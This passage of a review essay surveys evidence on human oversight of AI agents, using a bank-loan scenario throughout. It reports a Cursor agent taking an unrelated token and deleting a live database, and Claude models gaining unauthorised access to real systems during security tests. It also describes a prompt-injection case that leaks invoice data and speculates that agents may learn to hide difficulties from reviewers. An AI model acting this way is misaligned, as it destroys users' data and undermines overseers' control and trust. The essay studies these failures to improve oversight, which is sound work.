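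The visible failures seem to have made people more careful, but perhaps only for the next task. This result is tentative because only six people had a correct solution between the visible failure and the silent defect. The improvement in the second round is also hard to interpret, because participants had just learned how they did in the first, and one said this made them suspect a trap. Detection varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so 39% is not a general catch rate. A third of the solutions had silent defects, and people may look less carefully when they check agents that are usually right.

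### A better display and the same errors

In the coding experiment, participants had to find the important evidence themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make this easier by changing how an agent presents its work (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps beside screenshots.

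The first study tested the existing display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage that mistake because it shows a sensible plan but not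 how well the agent carried it out.

The third study compared the old display with a new one built around requirements and assumptions. The new display marked each requirement as completed, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. Participants judged two right answers and two wrong ones with each display.

Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting two more right answers. However, when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the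 old one.

The check marks may be part of the reason. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the new display showed a green mark. A wrong green mark beside "ratio above 1.25" in a credit memo could mislead a loan officer in the same way. With only 12 people, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which probably helped them with both displays.

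### A physician who approves an AI's diagnosis

A reviewer can look up or test answers about programming and ticket prices. Diagnosis is closer to lending, because the evidence is incomplete and a mistake can do lasting harm. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and leaves all individual advice to a physician.

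It has three agents, all based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The dialogue agent first takes the patient's history, then asks questions that help it choose between possible diagnoses, and finally summarises what it has learned so that the patient can correct it. A guardrail agent reads each reply before the patient does. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient, the guardrail agent rewrites it, making up to three attempts. After the interview, the third agent writes a medical note that begins with the patient's account and any measurements, followed by a diagnosis and a plan. The agent then drafts a message to the patient.

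A primary care physician later opens the note next to the full transcript. The physician can edit any part of the note, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until the physician approves it. Because the physician doesn't have to attend the interviews, one physician can review many cases in one sitting.

The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups who worked under the same rule and wrote the same kind of note. One group had 20 early-career physicians, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who in the United States often work under a physician's supervision. In a randomised crossover design, patient actors performed each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a member of each group. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them,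 and 19 others rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct, as graded by an LLM | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message sent to the patient, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
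| Cases where the reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study, so this comparison was not randomised. Physicians spent slightly longer reviewing g-AMIE's notes than the other two groups' notes, because g-AMIE's were longer. They described the work as demanding.

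The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Independent raters judged that the physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. These results agree with the meta-analyses, in which people lowered the performance of an AI that was better than they were.

Vedadi and colleagues offer other explanations. A diagnosis that is already very good has more room to get worse than to improve. The reviewers had not been trained to work this way, and they may have edited for purposes the raters did not share, such as billing. The edits also had benefits that the diagnosis score does not measure. Physicians consistently corrected details g-AMIE had made up or misremembered, and they often added advice about when to seek urgent care.

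The experiment cannot measure what share of errors people catch, because the researchers did not plant any. The patients were actors working from scripts with known answers. Real patients may leave out a symptom, contradict themselves or have two illnesses at once, and a physician would normally examine them. The human groups were also at a disadvantage, since clinicians do not usually interview patients by text without giving their opinion. The researchers, all employees of Google's parent company, warn against treating the table as a ranking of doctors, nurses and AI in ordinary practice.

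### What happened with real patients

A related system has since been tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults talk to AMIE before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic. This version was allowed to suggest possible diagnoses to the patient. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for any of four reasons, such as a risk of harm.

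The physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations. They stepped in with a remark three times, once to correct AMIE when it treated a past operation as upcoming. The true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, and the clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental-health complaints. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Raters found AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as good overall as the clinicians', but considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cheaper.

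The clinicians who saw the patients afterwards were meant to read AMIE's summary first. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they said they had not had the chance to. The clinic emailed the transcripts separately from its medical records, so better software might reduce this figure. Laboratory studies miss this kind of failure because their participants always open the file.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE or the live supervision improved care. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announced a trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, that could provide better evidence.

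Having people review AI drafts does not always save time, either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts of 24 patient reports and rated them about as good as their own. The work took as long as before because the physicians were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. A bank that has an officer check every figure in a memo should expect to save similarly little time, even if the memo is good.

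### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, tool calls and reports faster than anyone can read them, and they keep asking for approval. Tired users take shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. Because the agent does the work that would have kept users' knowledge fresh, they also become worse judges even when alert.

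Some of this argument is well supported. Experiments show that people accept plausible work after weak checks, and that knowledge of the subject helps them find errors. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems outside the laboratory. In some of the 695 documented incidents, supervision lapsed while the system was still working as expected.

The evidence that agents cause lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on older automation, users' own accounts, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM. Reduced connectivity during a task does not show that someone has become worse at checking essays. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents found about as many defects as those who rarely did, although a single session with 36 people could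 easily miss a gradual decline. A convincing test would measure the same reviewers' skill over months or years.

The slogan also combines two causes. Checking work carefully can itself be practice, for example when a loan officer recalculates the income from the tax return. People lose that practice when they delegate the work and then approve it without looking closely.

The most speculative part of the argument is a feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that leave out the difficulties. They might also learn which of their failures people tend to overlook. Both are plausible, but neither the experiments nor the usage records show them happening in deployed systems. Developers could reduce the risk by comparing approvals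 with an independent measure of whether the work was correct.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate a document, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a long plan, and that agents change faster than people can adapt. Participants in the coding experiment did better in the second round, which gives the objection some support. But they learned their results within the hour, while a loan officer may wait years to learn how a decision turned out.

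They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but respond that explanations can increase unwarranted trust and that no display can cure fatigue or replace missing expertise. People's higher confidence in wrong answers with the new Magentic-UI display supports this. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that rules require oversight now, and that training on human preferences depends on the same fallible judgement.

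Another response is to ask people to check less. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved most routine approvals of coding agents to automatic reviewers. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* that having clinicians review every AI output fails at scale and may make care less safe. Drawing on more than 350,000 conversations with a coaching tool, they recommend limits built into the design, automatic monitoring during conversations, and continuous evaluation by clinicians. Several of them work for the company that runs the tool, and they describe their experience without comparing it with full review. Checking less would still leave decisions such as large loans to a person, who would have fewer files to read and more time for each.

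### Which remedies have evidence

The best-tested remedy is to show reviewers more of what led to an action. The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which supplied catch rates for the cost calculation, tested four displays on 80 volunteers. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a document led the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asked to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name looked harmless, so a reviewer could recognise the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier steps.

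Volunteers caught 45% of the forbidden requests with the conventional prompt, 57% when they saw the exact details of the action, and 68% when they also saw the user's original restriction and a full log. They caught 76% with the best display, which contained the same facts as the log but also stated the combined consequence of the action and linked it to the relevant steps.

Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people the information at all. Stating the consequence reduced wrong approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Decisions took a median of 33 seconds with the consequence display, 39 with the log and 16 with the conventional prompt. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either the log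 or the consequence display.

For the bakery, a consequence display might read, "The loan meets the policy only if $18,000 from an insurer counts as income." The officer would find this far more useful than a list of the modules' steps, but some part of the system must first detect the connection between the payment and the policy. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the reviewer would have seen no warning about the rest.

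The evidence for showing users a list of the system's assumptions is weaker. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies liked the lists and sometimes found errors with them, but the controlled comparison showed no clear gain in accuracy. A list can include only assumptions the system has recognised. If the document reader never considered whether the insurance payout would recur, the memo would not mention it. Lists may still be useful for choices that depend on facts about the user, such as whether the family in the aquarium task lives in Washington State and qualifies for a discount.

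Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer should counter automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that interventions of this type can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the method for agents, though they acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. The 2021 experiment tested advice on individual decisions rather than long tasks done by an agent. A loan officer could take a few minutes to estimate the bakery's regular income from the tax return before opening the memo. Forming an independent opinion on the whole application would take most of the time the system was meant to save, so a bank would probably reserve this for large or unusual loans.

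Seeded errors are mistakes that an organisation plants in the work to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but they do not report a trial in which this improved the review of agents' work. The method is a sound way to measure the catch rate, which the bank needs for its cost calculation, but a precise estimate takes a fair number of planted errors. If an officer catches 4 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%, while if a group of officers catches 20 of 50, the range narrows to between 26% and 55%.

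Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. The coding experiment suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly, so planting one error a month would probably not help a bank much. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, because officers who learn to spot misspelt names will not necessarily learn to question an insurance payout. The bank would also have to remove every planted error before anyone acts on the memo.

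Rotation has the least direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues propose it for two purposes, which require different schedules. The bank can limit fatigue by moving officers to other tasks after a few hours of review, and preserve skill by having them handle some applications from start to finish without the system. None of these studies tested whether regular unaided work keeps reviewers of agents competent, so the case for it rests on Bainbridge's argument and on the better results of skilled programmers. The bank could also compare the officers' unaided decisions with the system's recommendations on the same files.

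Some organisations may prefer to monitor how long people spend on each review. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect. A sudden drop in review time could be a useful warning if the number of approvals stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people change their behaviour when a measure becomes a target. An officer who knows that the bank measures review time, for example, can leave the memo open without reading it.

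## Reports of particular systems and incidents

Experiments usually isolate one part of a system, such as the messages between two agents or the screen a reviewer sees. An account of a real project or accident follows all the parts together, sometimes for weeks. One case proves that something can happen, but not how often it does. Companies also choose what to publish. Most accounts of successful agent teams come from firms that sell agents or models, and an accident often becomes public only because a victim complains or a company discloses it.

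### Two posts from June 2025

On 12 June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised builders not to use multi-agent systems. The next day, Anthropic described the multi-agent system that runs Claude's research feature.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research, saves the plan outside its context window and starts three to five subagents that search at the same time. Each subagent returns condensed findings. The lead agent then decides whether to search further, and a final agent matches the report's claims to their sources.

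On an internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more computing. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from a larger token budget. Kim and colleagues kept token budgets roughly equal in their experiment.

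Early versions wasted much of this effort. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question or kept searching for sources that did not exist. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 and two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to give each subagent a goal, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits. The agents also preferred web pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. Human testers noticed this preference, which the automatic grading had missed.

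In Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) considers agents that build something together, using the example of a system that has to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. One agent makes the background and another makes the bird. The first misunderstands its task and produces something that looks like Super Mario Bros. Giving both agents the original request might prevent this, but they could still choose clashing visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan concludes that agents should share their full traces and that builders should remember that every action contains unstated decisions. The simplest design that follows both rules is a single agent, with another model to condense its history if the task runs long.

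The posts differ less than their titles suggest. Anthropic also considered most coding a poor fit for multi-agent systems, because less of it can be done in parallel. Its research subagents only read, so a bad search wastes tokens but does not conflict with other subagents' work.

Both companies have since moved towards a middle position. In a later guide, Anthropic advises builders to try a single agent first. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition now uses several agents on a task, as long as only one of them writes. A separate agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. These figures count only the bugs it found, so they don't show how many it missed. The reviewing agent works best if it starts without the coding agent's context.

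Cognition had less success with a small, cheap model that could call a stronger one. The small model was poor at detecting when it needed help and at choosing what to ask. A bank that relies on escalation could have the same problem.

In 2025, Yan expected the ability to pass context between agents to "come for free" as single agents got better at communicating with people. By April 2026, Cognition had needed to do a good deal of work specifically on that ability. Agents that managed other agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little information about, and wrote them as if the other agents had the same information they did.

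### Large teams that write software

Other companies went much further in 2026. In January, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported that Cursor, a coding-tool company, had hundreds of agents write a web browser. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a later project in which agents rebuilt the database program SQLite from its manual. At Anthropic, Carlini set agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, an existing set of tools for JavaScript developers, to the programming language Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

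| Project | Division of work | Automatic check | People's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Planners set tasks for hundreds of workers | Whether the code compiles and runs | Revised the instructions as the project went on | Over a million lines in about a week, but far from polished software |
| SQLite | Planners and workers, with separate agents for reviews and conflicts | Millions of database queries with known answers, hidden from the agents | Looked for shortcuts after each run | Every version of the new system passed all the queries, at a cost of $1,339 to $10,565 |
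| Compiler | 16 agents claim tasks, with no orchestrator | Test suites and comparison with an established compiler | Designed the tests | 100,000 lines for just under $20,000, able to build the Linux operating system |
| Bun | 64 copies of Claude | A test suite with a million assertions | Read outputs and adjusted the process | Over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000 |

The figures for Bun's agents and their cost come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

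Cursor's first design gave all agents equal status. They claimed tasks in one shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so twenty of them did the work of two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks, because no agent was responsible for the whole browser they were building.

Lin describes the design that replaced this one in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to another planner, which can divide that part further. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and then sends its planner a report that includes any doubts and departures from the plan. Cursor had also tried an agent that checked and combined everyone's work, but hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it.

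Carlini's agents also used locks, but with a separate file for each task. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one pick another. This worked while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could work on a different failure. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant test. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

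Carlini changed the test so that the agents could work in parallel again, each on different bugs. The new test used GCC, an established compiler, for a random selection of most of the kernel's files, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files that the agents' compiler had handled, and further rounds could narrow down which ones. Few projects can copy this method, because it needs a trusted, finished version of the thing the agents are trying to build.

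A strict check can also slow a large team of agents. When Cursor required every change to the browser to be fully correct, many agents rushed to fix the same small error and got in one another's way. Lin's team accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggested cleaning them up before release. A bank could similarly tolerate errors in early drafts of a memo, but not in payments.

In the SQLite project, Lin's team compared Cursor's old system with an improved one. With one model, Grok 4.5, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between edits in less than two hours, when the team paused it. The new system had fewer than a thousand in four hours. Its planners make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents, and a neutral agent settles conflicts. Some reviewing agents see the worker's full record, and others see only the code. Lin found that no single kind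 of reviewer caught everything but that different kinds caught more together, as one would expect if they share fewer blind spots.

The agents did not know the hidden queries existed, so they could not write code just to pass them. But a perfect score still left much about the code's quality unmeasured. With one combination of models, both systems eventually passed every query, but the old system's database engine took 64,305 lines of code and the new system's took 9,908, which would be much easier to maintain.

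### What people did in these projects

Lin writes that the browser system needed no intervention once it had started, but people had already changed its instructions several times. The earlier instructions were too vague. Agents following them spent their effort on obscure features, settled on a structure that could not grow into a full browser, and used existing software components that Lin wanted them to write themselves.

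Carlini likewise put most of the work into tests and other feedback. Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that stopped such changes. The compiler still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. Chris Lattner, who has designed several widely used compilers, reviewed the code. According to Willison's summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the writing of code.

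Bun is the most useful of these cases for judging human involvement because people already relied on the software. Sumner describes monitoring the agents for most of the 11 days, reading their outputs by hand and having Claude change the process when something went wrong (quoted in Willison, 2026). Nobody could have checked a million new lines in that time, so Sumner mostly supervised the process and relied on the tests to verify the code.

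Carlini, who used to break into companies' software to test its security, felt uneasy about this way of working. Programmers can easily assume the job is done when the tests pass, and they may release software that none of them has personally verified.

### Proofs that a program can check

Proof checkers in mathematics are much stricter than test suites, because an accepted proof covers every case the theorem describes, while a test suite tries only particular cases. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or agents write a theorem and its proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof against the rules of logic.

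OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that the equations do, even if the force acting on the fluid is smooth.

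OpenAI's researchers started agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and on some easier problems. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Agents could message others in their group. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the researchers used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the other groups.

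The agents found the proof after about 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and have it checked. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, and an OpenAI researcher put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The proof relies heavily on a strategy from before the project began, which Quanta credits to two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

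In OpenAI's project, Lean checked the proof after the agents had found it, whereas *Maestro* (2026) uses Lean during the search. Parallel workers try to prove the unfinished parts of a shared Lean project, and one coordinator oversees the whole proof. Long proofs require many choices about how to break the problem into parts, and even a broad search can miss the one route that works. Workers therefore give the coordinator more information than whether they succeeded.

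*Bolzano* (2026) divides work similarly but has a weaker verifier. In each round, several LLMs attempt a proof in parallel, another criticises the attempts and updates shared notes, and another writes a summary. The proofs remain candidates until a person or a formal system checks them. The critic in the bank's loan system is also an LLM, so its approval does not establish correctness either.

With a proof-checking kernel, errors no longer multiply along the chain in the usual way, because the kernel rejects a faulty proof however confident the agents are. The agents can then try again, which takes more computing. Even with 10,000 agents, the project needs only one valid proof to succeed.

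The kernel cannot check whether the theorem written in Lean is the one people meant to prove. Quanta points out that a person still has to compare the two, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) considers human review necessary wherever the intended meaning goes beyond what the kernel checks. The survey also warns against crediting teamwork among agents too quickly, because adding agents can increase specialisation, parallel attempts and total computing at the same time. Only comparisons on equal budgets can show which of these helped.

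### Which decisions have such a test

Yan observed in 2026 that the best-known demonstrations of large teams of coding agents share "a simple, verifiable success criterion", which most real software lacks. Each team also had a single goal, whereas the agents in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment served developers with separate requests. The teams could keep trying because a failed attempt did no harm outside the project.

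Parts of a complex decision can be checked quickly, even though the whole decision cannot. No quick test can show whether the bakery will repay its loan, but a program can check the analyst's division, confirm that each figure appears on the page cited, and compare the ratio with the bank's policy. The bank can test its document reader on old tax returns that an accountant has already gone through. A program can exclude the $18,000 insurance payout only if someone has written a rule about one-off income and the document reader has labelled the payment correctly.

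The bank could compare the system's recommendations with the outcomes of old loans, but it would learn little about the applicants it refused, and the results might change with the economy. In other fields, too, the testable part of a decision can be the smaller part. Software can check whether a bridge design will carry the required load, but not whether the town should pay for a bridge.

A builder could reasonably give the testable parts of such a decision to a large team of agents, but the success of the compiler or the Navier–Stokes proof is not a good reason to give them the parts that can't be tested.

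### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, had a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 do a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reconstructs what happened from Crane's public post and an interview.

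The agent found that some login credentials did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token allowed every kind of operation, including deletion. The agent sent the command, and Railway deleted the live database and its backup, completing the whole sequence in nine seconds.

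| Link in the chain | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The credentials did not match | The agent could have stopped and asked Crane |
| The agent took a token from an unrelated file | The harness could have blocked access to files outside the task |
| The token allowed any operation | A token with narrower permissions could not have deleted the volume |
| The volume had the same name in the test and live systems | Different names, or a token valid only in the test system |
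| Railway carried out the command at once | A confirmation step or a delay before deletion |
| The backup went with the database | A backup stored elsewhere under separate permissions |

Crane was at the computer but could not react in time. A human on the loop is little use against a single irreversible command. A person who had to approve the command beforehand might have stopped it if the approval request had made clear that the command would delete live customer data. If the request had shown only the volume's name, Crane could have mistaken the volume for the test copy.

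Crane had also written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but these were only instructions to the model.

Most of the details come from Crane, who had good reason to emphasise the other companies' failings. The confession in the title of Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, is the agent's explanation of what it had done. A model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with why it acted, so the record of its commands is better evidence.

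Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The agent made its mistake in seconds, and the delay gives a person two days to notice such a mistake.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed the traces of its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during some of these tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by early September.

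The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a system prepared for the purpose. According to their prompts, they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test environment, which another company provided, connected to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public versions. When they went outside the exercise in search of a solution, they treated real systems as part of it.

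In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and to traces from outside the period of the incidents.

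Blocking internet access, or having the harness enforce a list of permitted addresses, would have prevented the incidents whatever the models did. The models could also have stopped when they saw signs that a system was real. A person watching live might have noticed the unfamiliar systems, but Anthropic found the first three incidents by reading traces afterwards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which a model had internet access because testers deliberately provided it, not because of a misconfiguration. In this test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Better isolation was not an option because the test required a connection, so the testers would have needed to limit what the model could do with it.

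Unusually, the total number of runs is known for these incidents. TechSpot reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the first three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. This rate is not the chance that a model with internet access will break into a real system. If most of the runs had no working connection, the rate among the others would be higher. The tests also asked models to break into systems, which few businesses ask of their agents. Incidents at other companies will remain unknown unless those companies carry out similar reviews and publish the results.

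### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-based military system from the software company Palantir, helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

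Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and had said that a human makes the final decision.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what information the person who approved the strike received, or whether the reported warnings reached that person. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that pace does not show how long people spent reviewing each target. Several people may have worked in parallel, and they may have examined some targets long before the war.

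If outdated intelligence was the cause, human approval would have helped only if the approver had a newer source, since checking a proposed target against the same old record would reveal no discrepancy. The system could have displayed the age of its information or refused to proceed until someone obtained a recent image. If people had given warnings that others ignored, the military would have needed a rule that any such warning halts the strike until someone resolves it. If the approver had the right information but no time to read it, the military would have needed to assign fewer targets to each person.

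## Proposals and rules for how much autonomy to allow

In the PocketOS and security-test incidents, a misplaced access token and a misconfigured network determined how far the agents could go. Researchers, lawmakers and companies have proposed ways to set such limits deliberately, but they disagree about how much a person should have to approve.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were sorting automation into levels long before LLMs existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also cites SAE J3016, the scale for self-driving cars, as evidence that regulation can be based on such levels.

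*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats this as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability and what its tools allow. For example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than one that can browse, write code and edit files but must consult its user before each action.

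The scale has five levels, named after the user's role. The table applies them to the loan system.

| Level and role | How the bank would work | What must be true before the bank moves up a level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The officer works through the file and asks a module for a summary or a calculation | Modules can finish a single task, such as listing all debts, without supervision |
| 2, collaborator | The officer interviews the owner while the modules read the documents, and the officer can take over any task | The system can plan and carry out the work on a whole file |
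| 3, consultant | The system runs the file and asks the officer for knowledge it lacks, such as how the owner will run two shops | Files that go wrong are nearly always among those on which the system asks for help |
| 4, approver | The system finishes the file, and the officer supplies missing passwords and signs or refuses | Errors are so rare, or so cheap to reverse, that reviewing every file costs more than it saves |
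| 5, observer | The system approves and pays out loans, and the officer can read the log or shut everything down | |

The system described so far is closest to Level 4, because the officer receives a finished memo. Feng and colleagues consider that level best for large numbers of low-stakes decisions, and recommend Level 1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise. By that guidance, Level 4 is wrong for the bakery's $250,000 loan. But the bank could use different levels for different tasks. It could let the researcher search the web at Level 5, handle small loans at Level 4, and use the modules only as the officer's assistants on large or unusual loans.

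Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates from an outside body, confirming that an agent operates at a given level and no higher. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help. If it missed a target success rate, they would run it again with a person who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reached the target.

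This test fits poorly with the rest of the proposal because it measures how much help an agent needs, which depends largely on its capability, while the researchers define autonomy as a design choice. A bank could still require an officer to sign every memo from a system that passed the test without help. The test is still useful for finding the highest level of autonomy the bank should consider.

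### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users hand over control. They collected descriptions of agents from research, industry surveys, products and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks by the values involved, such as accuracy, safety and privacy. Some benefits also grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can do more for its user. But an inaccuracy that leads a simple system to pick the wrong tool can spread through later steps of a more autonomous one. Misplaced trust adds to the harm. An outsider who hijacks an agent and makes it send out confidential data can use that data to damage the user's finances and find further victims.

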